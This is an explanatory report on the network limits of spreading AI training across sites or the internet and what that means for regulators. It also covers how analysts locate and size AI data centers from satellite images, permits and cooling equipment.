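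A Rubin GPU has 1.6 Tbps of bandwidth outside its rack, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. Its bandwidth inside the rack is 15 to 18 times as high, although this may overstate the gap because manufacturers often add both directions together when they quote speeds within a rack. Si and colleagues put the difference at about eight times for servers with H100 chips. For Google's chips it is 48 times, but the gap is narrowing because Google Cloud doubled the speed of the links inside the pod in this generation and made the data center network up to four times as fast.

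Tom's Hardware reports that Google's data center network connects up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center and can extend to more than a million across several sites.

Meta's measurements show that the delay between two GPUs grows with distance. Compared with the delay within a rack, it is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The shared links between zones and those between buildings can both carry only about 36% of what the GPUs could send at once. Moving half the cluster to a neighboring building therefore increases delay but does not reduce bandwidth further.

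The table's fiber figures come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. One pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, and a developer can lay as many pairs as it will pay for. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that large providers usually offer 10 to 400 Gbps on the public internet, with a delay of up to 200 milliseconds between the United States and Australia.

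### Synchronizing a 671-billion-parameter model

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3 to show what these differences mean for data parallelism. Suppose each participant has a full copy of the model and stores each number in the gradient as 32 bits. It has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits

Epoch AI divides this by 60 Mbps, a typical upload speed for a home connection, and gets about 8 days for one synchronization. Repeating it 235,000 times would take some 5,000 years. The same division for faster connections gives:

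| Connection | One synchronization | 235,000 synchronizations |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 Mbps | 8 days | About 5,000 years |
| Business internet, 10 Gbps | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One data center link, 400 Gbps | 107 seconds | 291 days |
| One pair of fibers, 51 Tbps | 0.84 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 2,000 data center links in parallel | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 hours |

If the run lasted 100 days, each step would take about 37 seconds. Sending the gradient over a single 400 Gbps link would nearly quadruple that time, while using 2,000 links, with each chip sending only its own slice, would add almost nothing. Large clusters normally have that many links. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has 72 ports of 400 Gbps, so 28 racks have more than 2,000.

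Most of the calculation's simplifications exaggerate the problem. Sending 16 bits per number instead of 32 would halve all the times in the table. Chips can also send gradients while they calculate, and developers have methods for synchronizing less often or sending less data.

Other simplifications make the task look easier than it is. A home computer could not hold a copy of the model. The calculation also assumes that every link runs at full speed without delay and that every batch is the maximum size, but developers usually start with smaller batches, which require more steps. None of this would close the gap between 8 days and 37 seconds, so ordinary data parallelism over home connections is unworkable for a model of this size. Between two sites with a dedicated fiber link, by contrast, a single pair of fibers completes the exchange in under a second.

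### What happens when the links get slower

Bonato and colleagues modeled how slower links would affect real training runs. They recorded every exchange in a training step and calculated how long the step would take with other delays and bandwidths. Their largest recording was of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model from xAI with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs. Raising the delay between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increased the calculated step time from about 11 seconds to 31. With only 16 GPUs, the same change added less than 0.3% to the step time.

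The difference arises because delays add up along a chain of messages. On 4,096 GPUs, about 22,500 messages had to follow one another, so one extra millisecond on each added roughly 20 seconds. Bandwidth made almost no difference to Grok-1, but cutting it to 20 Gbps made the step nearly 30 times as long for Llama 70B on 128 GPUs.

The Grok-1 result suggests that a developer cannot scatter the parts of a cluster at random. It does not show that training across two sites 200 kilometers apart would take almost three times as long. The model applies a one-millisecond delay, the time a signal needs to travel through 200 kilometers of fiber, to every link between servers, as if each server were 200 kilometers from the next. It also keeps the schedule that the software chose for a single cluster. A developer with two sites would keep most of the messages inside each site and send only gradients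 between them.

### Failures, staff and power

Co-location also makes a cluster easier to run. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* explains that one failed chip can stop the whole computation in a tightly linked system. With 100,000 GPUs, failures are frequent. Google designed the TPU 8t system to route data around faulty links automatically, and aims for more than 97% productive time. Meta divides its cluster into groups of about 4,000 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a machine fails, its group drops out while the others continue, and the group can rejoin after it is repaired.

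One site needs one repair crew and one stock of spare parts, and its buildings can share substations, backup power and cooling equipment. A second site duplicates much of this. Epoch AI notes that long links between sites can also fail, and that splitting a run makes it harder to schedule work and save backup copies. A developer using several sites also has to deal with more than one permitting authority, find skilled workers in each place and get permission to lay fiber between the sites.

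A developer that commits to separate sites also risks being unable to use a better training method discovered later. Any method that works across several sites also works in one, but a method that needs much more communication might work only in one. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single large campus whenever they can get enough power for it.

### What physics requires and what is only cheaper

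A developer can fix a shortage of bandwidth by buying more fiber or network equipment, although networks already account for about a fifth of the cost of training a frontier model, according to an estimate that Bonato and colleagues cite. Delay is harder to overcome, because no signal travels faster than light, and signals in ordinary fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how delay limits a training run. In their simplified model, each layer involves two multiplications in the forward pass and two stages in the backward pass, all in sequence. This gives:

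Minimum duration = steps × 4 × layers × delay per stage

"Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training" assumes a delay of 9 microseconds from the chip and network combined. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per training step, however many chips the developer buys. By the paper's estimates for a three-month run, data movement starts to waste a significant share of the chips' time above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and delay makes runs above about 10³¹ FLOP impossible. The lower threshold is 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Both thresholds are rough and depend heavily on how large a batch can usefully be.

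The formula also gives the delay from splitting every layer between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds, adding 2 seconds to every step and more than five days over 235,000 steps. This would be a nuisance in a 100-day run but would not make it impossible. A run with smaller batches and many more steps would lose much more time.

The amount of data would be a bigger obstacle. With 63 million tokens per batch, 100 layers and 10,000 activations per token (round numbers for a large model), tensor parallelism moves about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits per step, nearly 100 times as much as the gradient exchange in Epoch AI's example. Enough fiber could carry it, but the developer would have no reason to pay for it when data parallelism can link the same two sites with about 1% of the traffic.

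With current methods, only the chips that share one copy of the model physically need to be close together, because they exchange data at every layer. Groups that hold separate copies could be on different campuses. In Meta's case, each group has about 4,000 GPUs and, at the power figures for H100s, needs about 6 megawatts of IT power, which does not stand out among ordinary data centers. Meta has good commercial reasons to put 25 of these groups in neighboring buildings, but those reasons would weaken if power were scarce or if a law applied only to large sites.

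A regulator can rely for longer on the need for fast links within each group of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these links to check and enforce rules.

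## Judging how far training can be spread across sites

A company with dedicated fiber between its data centers may lose only a few percent of its training speed by keeping copies of a model 1,000 kilometers apart. Groups that train over ordinary internet connections have produced working models, but their largest well-documented run, from early 2026, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

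Multi-site training and internet training pose different problems for a regulator. In multi-site training, one developer spreads a run over several data centers joined by dedicated links, so a single company still answers for all the chips. Internet training pools many small sets of chips over ordinary connections, and the chips may belong to dozens of people in several countries. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say policy debates often confuse the two. They call multi-site training "distributed" and internet training "decentralised", but other writers use either word for both.

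### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a developer could do a 10-gigawatt training run without finding 10 gigawatts in one place. The design uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand on the local grid peaks. The developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

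Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagined using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would use data parallelism and synchronize after every batch.

The design works only if combining the gradients takes much less time than processing the batch. Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, its estimate of the largest size that would still be useful with so much data. This gives:

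Training steps = 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million

Time per step = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI allowed 5% of that time, about 250 milliseconds, for synchronization. Even if the chips sat idle throughout, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.

Synchronization time depends on latency and bandwidth. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in 190 milliseconds. The total is about 220 milliseconds.

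Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Each link needs about 120 pairs of fibers, and burying them accounts for most of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, a total of $410 million. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and filling them with servers another $150 billion, so the network adds less than half a percent to the construction cost.

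The batch size is the most questionable assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from published experiments to a dataset far larger than any developer has used. If the largest useful batch were a tenth as big, each step would last half a second. The 24 milliseconds of signal delay would then use up the whole 5% allowance, and buying more fiber would not help. The developer could still hide some of the delay by sending parts of the gradient while the chips calculated the rest. Epoch AI also doubted that these plants could spare so much capacity for data centers, and chose them to show that the region has the power.

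A developer might accept the trouble of running 23 sites because large grid connections are slow to get. US requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, since a smaller customer is easier to replace. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centers that agree to cut their use during 22 hours a year, but that capacity is scattered. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for runs above 10 gigawatts.

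Under this design, someone trying to find the run from outside would have 23 large sites to look for instead of one gigantic one. Even the smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would be well above the minimum size for Epoch AI's list of large data centers.

### Runs that have already crossed sites

Google trained its first Gemini model, released in 2023, at several sites. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Google put a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs and synchronized the groups within and between data centers. Google also split Gemini 2.5's training among neighboring buildings, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the data centers used for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 are not public, so these runs do not show how far apart sites can be.

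NVIDIA has published a test of training across two cities, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025. The company first ran training for Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so the split run was 96% as fast as the Chicago run. The software combined gradients inside each data center before sending them to the other city, and it sent them in pieces so that the chips could keep calculating during the transfer.

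In NVIDIA's test, a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two cities and back, about twice what 1,000 kilometers of fiber should require. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment along the way adds delay. If Epoch AI's network had the same problem, each synchronization would take about 245 milliseconds, just within the limit. NVIDIA, which sells networking equipment as well as chips, used less than a thousandth as many GPUs as the 10-gigawatt design calls for. The test is good evidence that distance alone does not prevent multi-site training, but weaker evidence that dozens of huge sites would work together as smoothly.

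Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and a dedicated network links it to the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the two sites roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason for spreading out, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) likewise reports that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of fiber for this network, some built for the purpose and some acquired years earlier.

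Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive as saying the network can carry up to 400 Tbps. At that speed, sending the gradient of a two-trillion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, would take less than a tenth of a second. Sending the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take about three seconds, which would slow a run that had to send one every five seconds. Microsoft says the sites will train new models together, but in its account of the Atlanta opening it does not name any model already trained across both.

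Smaller companies are starting to link sites too. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced in July that the cloud company WhiteFiber had joined two clusters of Nvidia H200 chips, 52 miles apart, with 111.2 Tbps of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers and chips to link sites. It also reports that AI chips are gaining speed faster than the networks that connect them. Better chips therefore make a distant site harder to use unless its links also improve.

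Governments could use multi-site training to combine chips that are too scattered for a frontier run. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) considered this for Europe in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organization RAND. They counted about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation there at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Linking smaller sites would let several countries process grid connections at once and give each some of the benefit of hosting the project, but it would not add any chips. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, they expect Europe to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

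At 30% utilization, 123,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. Europe could thus have matched one leading training run of 2025 by devoting every chip in the count to it. The count probably leaves out much of the hardware on both sides of the Atlantic, since Epoch AI put the world total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The ratio of about eleven to one is probably more reliable than either side's total.

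### Synchronizing less often

A group without dedicated fiber has to cut the amount of data it sends by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Most internet training does this with some version of DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains its copy alone on its own data, for anywhere from a few dozen to 500 steps.
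3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result records how far its copy has moved, and in which direction.
4. The participants average these results and use the average to update the original copy. The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the model. Everyone begins the next round from the updated copy.

If participants synchronize every 500 steps instead of every step, training DeepSeek-V3 would take 470 synchronizations instead of 235,000. Over a 10 Gbps business connection, these would take 24 days in total instead of 32 years. Over a home connection they would still take about ten years, so a model of that size also needs compression.

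DiLoCo does not produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. Each participant trains its own copy without the others' updates until the round ends, so the copies drift apart. The drift grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments that Charles and colleagues published in 2025, estimated that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same result. This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, but it suggests that DiLoCo suits a company with eight large sites better than a network of 10,000 volunteers.

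Google has since removed much of the waiting. In 2025 its researchers published Streaming DiLoCo, a method in which participants synchronize one part of the model at a time and keep training during the transfer. Participants still had to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken cluster held up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors collects the updates that are ready, waits briefly for late ones, and gives more weight to updates from participants that have processed more data. If a cluster fails, the others keep training, and it can rejoin once it is repaired.

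The researchers trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with eight separate groups of chips. It scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters also matched ordinarily trained models of the same size. These results suggest that the compute penalty with eight participants may now be smaller than a factor of 1.5, but they are not conclusive, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute might change test scores by no more than the usual variation between runs. The groups also synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps, so their copies had much less time to drift apart than if they had synchronized every 500 steps.

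*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an article for Google DeepMind, describes how a team used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with only 2 to 5 Gbps between them. The run finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training.

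Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can usually supply a few gigabits per second. A company that owns several large sites could therefore train across them without laying new cables. Google is interested in the method as much for coping with chip failures as for training across distant sites. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a run split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue.

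### Sending less data

Participants can also shrink each update by storing each number with fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the numbers that matter most (sparsification). Both methods lose information, so each participant records what it left out and adds that to a later update.

SparseLoCo, the method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines these techniques with DiLoCo's rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet. The software divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

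Uncompressed block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Compressed block = 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

Compression made each update 146 times smaller, and the participants sent one only every 30 steps. Together, these cut the traffic to about 1/4,400 of what ordinary 32-bit synchronization would have needed.

Each round took 20 minutes of calculation and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so the chips were calculating about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

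The bandwidth figures for Covenant-72B are not quite consistent. By the arithmetic above, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. With 20 participants, each has to download the other 19 updates, which takes more than 4 gigabits per second to finish in 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second, at which the downloads alone would take ten minutes. They may have meant megabytes, in which case participants needed a good business connection.

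Pluralis Research, another company in the field, trains models without requiring every participant to hold the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and gave each participant one stage, so a gaming GPU had enough memory to hold its part. Participants compressed activations about a hundredfold before passing them between stages. This approach works better for larger models, because widening a model increases the computation at each stage faster than the data the stage has to send.

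The run lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For a given amount of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. The finished model came close to a comparison model that the researchers trained conventionally.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing. The machines that do it download a recent copy of the model and send back text, without exchanging gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes.

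Developers often let a machine's copy of the model fall two to five updates behind, so the machine can fetch the next version while it works with the old one. Only the chips that update the model need fast links to each other.

Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether spreading out the work caused this. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

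As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of a developer's compute, more of the work can run on scattered machines, which weakens the case for co-location even if ordinary training changes little. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Ege Erdil (a co-author of the work on data movement limits) cautioned that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning well.

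### How large internet runs have become

The usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, since each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For three internet runs with published details, this gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
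|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/19,000 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 70B had trained on almost twice as many tokens. The models differ in their data as well as their training method, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet can roughly match a conventionally trained model from 2023.

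Covenant-72B may not be the largest model trained this way. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that it and China Mobile trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections. The company made this claim in a press release during the week of publicity for Covenant-72B, and in the same release promised to retrain the model in public. More parameters also do not make a training run larger unless the model is trained on enough data.

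In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, and Pluralis-8B falls below it.

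The supply of willing participants is likely to limit growth sooner than bandwidth will. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as training GPT-4 took, although Kryś and colleagues warn that raw speed on protein simulations does not carry over directly to AI. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has a network with about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By comparison, the main startups working on training over the internet had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025.

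Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but it could reach a regulator's fixed threshold sooner. One more year of 20-fold growth in compute from Covenant-72B would bring a run to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### Detection and shutdown

Kryś and colleagues fear that governments will lose the ability to detect and stop large training runs. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough of it to report, and the companies would struggle to notice the split unless they shared customer information. In a network whose participants coordinate among themselves, a government might have nobody it could order to stop the run.

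The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, however they arrange the chips, and a government can track what those companies buy. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute. Each site in a multi-site run would still be too big to hide, and laying fiber between the sites would take large, visible construction projects.

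The argument from ownership is the strongest, since it holds wherever the chips are. The argument from size depends on how large the run is. Every site in the 10-gigawatt design would be conspicuous. But a run like Grok 4 needs about 142 megawatts of IT power on H100s, so if its developer split it equally between two sites, each site would fall below the 100-megawatt minimum for Epoch AI's list. The argument from fiber has weakened, because Microsoft used some existing cables and Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed no special cables.

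Spreading chips across sites to stay below registration limits is likely to be affordable at lower thresholds but much more expensive near the frontier. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that regulators must design their rules to detect this practice.

Training over the internet escapes detection by power use. Eight B200s with their share of networking need about 17 kilowatts, less than two ordinary data center racks, so a typical participant in Covenant-72B would not have stood out to a utility or in satellite images. But the project itself was public. It depended on strangers joining, so it recruited openly and recorded participants' contributions on a blockchain.

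Stopping such a run may also be easier than the word "decentralised" suggests. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that every training project so far had relied on central control, and the two runs from 2026 did too. Pluralis operated the program that admitted machines to its run. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use. An order to Pluralis or Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the training, at least until the participants found a substitute.

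A government would have fewer options against a network that had removed these central points, but it could still limit the supply of chips. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because the new methods change where a developer can put its chips without reducing the number it needs. The methods may even increase that number if the penalty for having many participants persists.

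## Finding large AI data centers from outside

Anyone with internet access and money for satellite images can find many of the world's large AI data centers. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had used news reports, public permits and commercial images to locate sites with about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its power estimates are usually accurate enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one, but not to determine whether a site is just above or just below a legal limit. The method also depends on companies announcing their projects and filing permits, which a government trying to hide a site would not do.

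### From a lead to a location

Analysts cannot afford to examine every building in a country. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organization, says commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, imaging all of China once would cost more than $140 million. Analysts therefore start with a lead that narrows the search to a county or a town.

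Leads on data center locations come from company announcements, news, social media and commercial databases. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Its analysts scanned Madison County in Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center nearby.

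Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites let analysts see cleared land and new roofs but not equipment, because each pixel covers a square ten meters across. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images with pixels 30 centimeters across or smaller, which they usually have to buy.

Permits can give a data center's exact address. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the power fails, and US owners normally need an air quality permit for them. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often includes the owner's name and the blueprints. For one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, the plans include 238 emergency generators. Total generator capacity often matches a site's peak power needs, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup.

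Images show how much of what a company described in its permits has been built. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, so a forecast based on the original plans would have given too early a date.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, pale roofs. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the power grid. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the building. Generators are plain boxes in a row along a wall. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

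Cooling is the most useful of these signs because AI chips produce so much heat in so little space. In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, absorbs their heat, and passes it to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Epoch AI describes two common ways to get rid of this heat. Cooling towers evaporate some of the water to cool the rest, while air-cooled chillers use fans to blow outside air over refrigerator coils. Both need open air, so the equipment usually stands where a satellite can photograph it.

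None of these signs is certain. The Federation of American Scientists notes that operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put substations indoors, and that water-cooled chillers usually stand inside the building. A substation next to a data center may serve a different customer. The Federation's analyst, who has worked professionally with satellite images for years, doubts anyone can reliably pick out large data centers without already knowing roughly where they are.

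### From fans to megawatts

Researchers can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that his team relies on cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate of IT power is then:

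IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from IT hardware, so total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document says that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

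144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1%. However, the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove, so the analyst still has to estimate how much of it comes from computers. With Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for a Google site, 210.5 megawatts of cooling could correspond to 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI has found only two cases in which it could check its model's estimate of cooling capacity against a known figure, and the estimate was very close in both. For other sites, it compared the model's results with estimates from other evidence, such as the number of chips. The results were 77% to 118% of those estimates, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half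 to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI analyzed the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned what the equipment was. A similar mistake that doubled the estimate for a smaller building might have gone unnoticed.

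### Checking one source against another

Combining several kinds of evidence gives a more reliable estimate of a data center's power capacity than counting fans. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, some that reported the power directly and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. Their estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. An analyst who had only the highest estimate would have overestimated each building's power by 29%.

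Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is wide for a regulator. If it estimates a site at 100 megawatts, there is a one in five chance that the true figure is below 71 or above 140 megawatts. If a law applied to sites above 100 megawatts, such an estimate could justify an inspection but could not prove that the owner had broken the law.

The Federation of American Scientists compared images with public records at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation was about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation inferred that it supplied another 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's announcement that xAI had requested an additional 150 megawatts, which would bring the site to 300. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from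 about 200 to 500 megawatts. That range included the true figure but is too wide to be much use without the utility's records.

### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images can also show whether a company's claims about its progress are true. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

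Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it said that the building's steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the press release was optimistic or timed to make the project look further along, though it allowed that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

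Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 revealed a possible violation of the law. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but that the photographs, taken in spring 2025, showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The local authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Someone had commissioned an airplane to take the original photographs, although the Federation believes satellite images would have worked too. An outsider could check this rule by counting turbines in a photograph, but a limit on training compute would be much harder to check this way.

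### Whether the site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips or a power connection, so Epoch AI looks for signs that the cooling has started. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the image. Visible water vapor from cooling towers and staff cars parked outside can also suggest that the building is in use.

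Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies these signs to each building at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Colored streaks on the fans indicated that Building 1 was operating in June 2025. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but the analysts did not count it because they saw no vapor and a crane still stood over the building. Counting it would have roughly doubled their estimate for that month. By May they could see colored streaks and parked cars, so they added it. Building 5 was running by August, which brought the site's estimated IT power to 170 megawatts, four times the March estimate.

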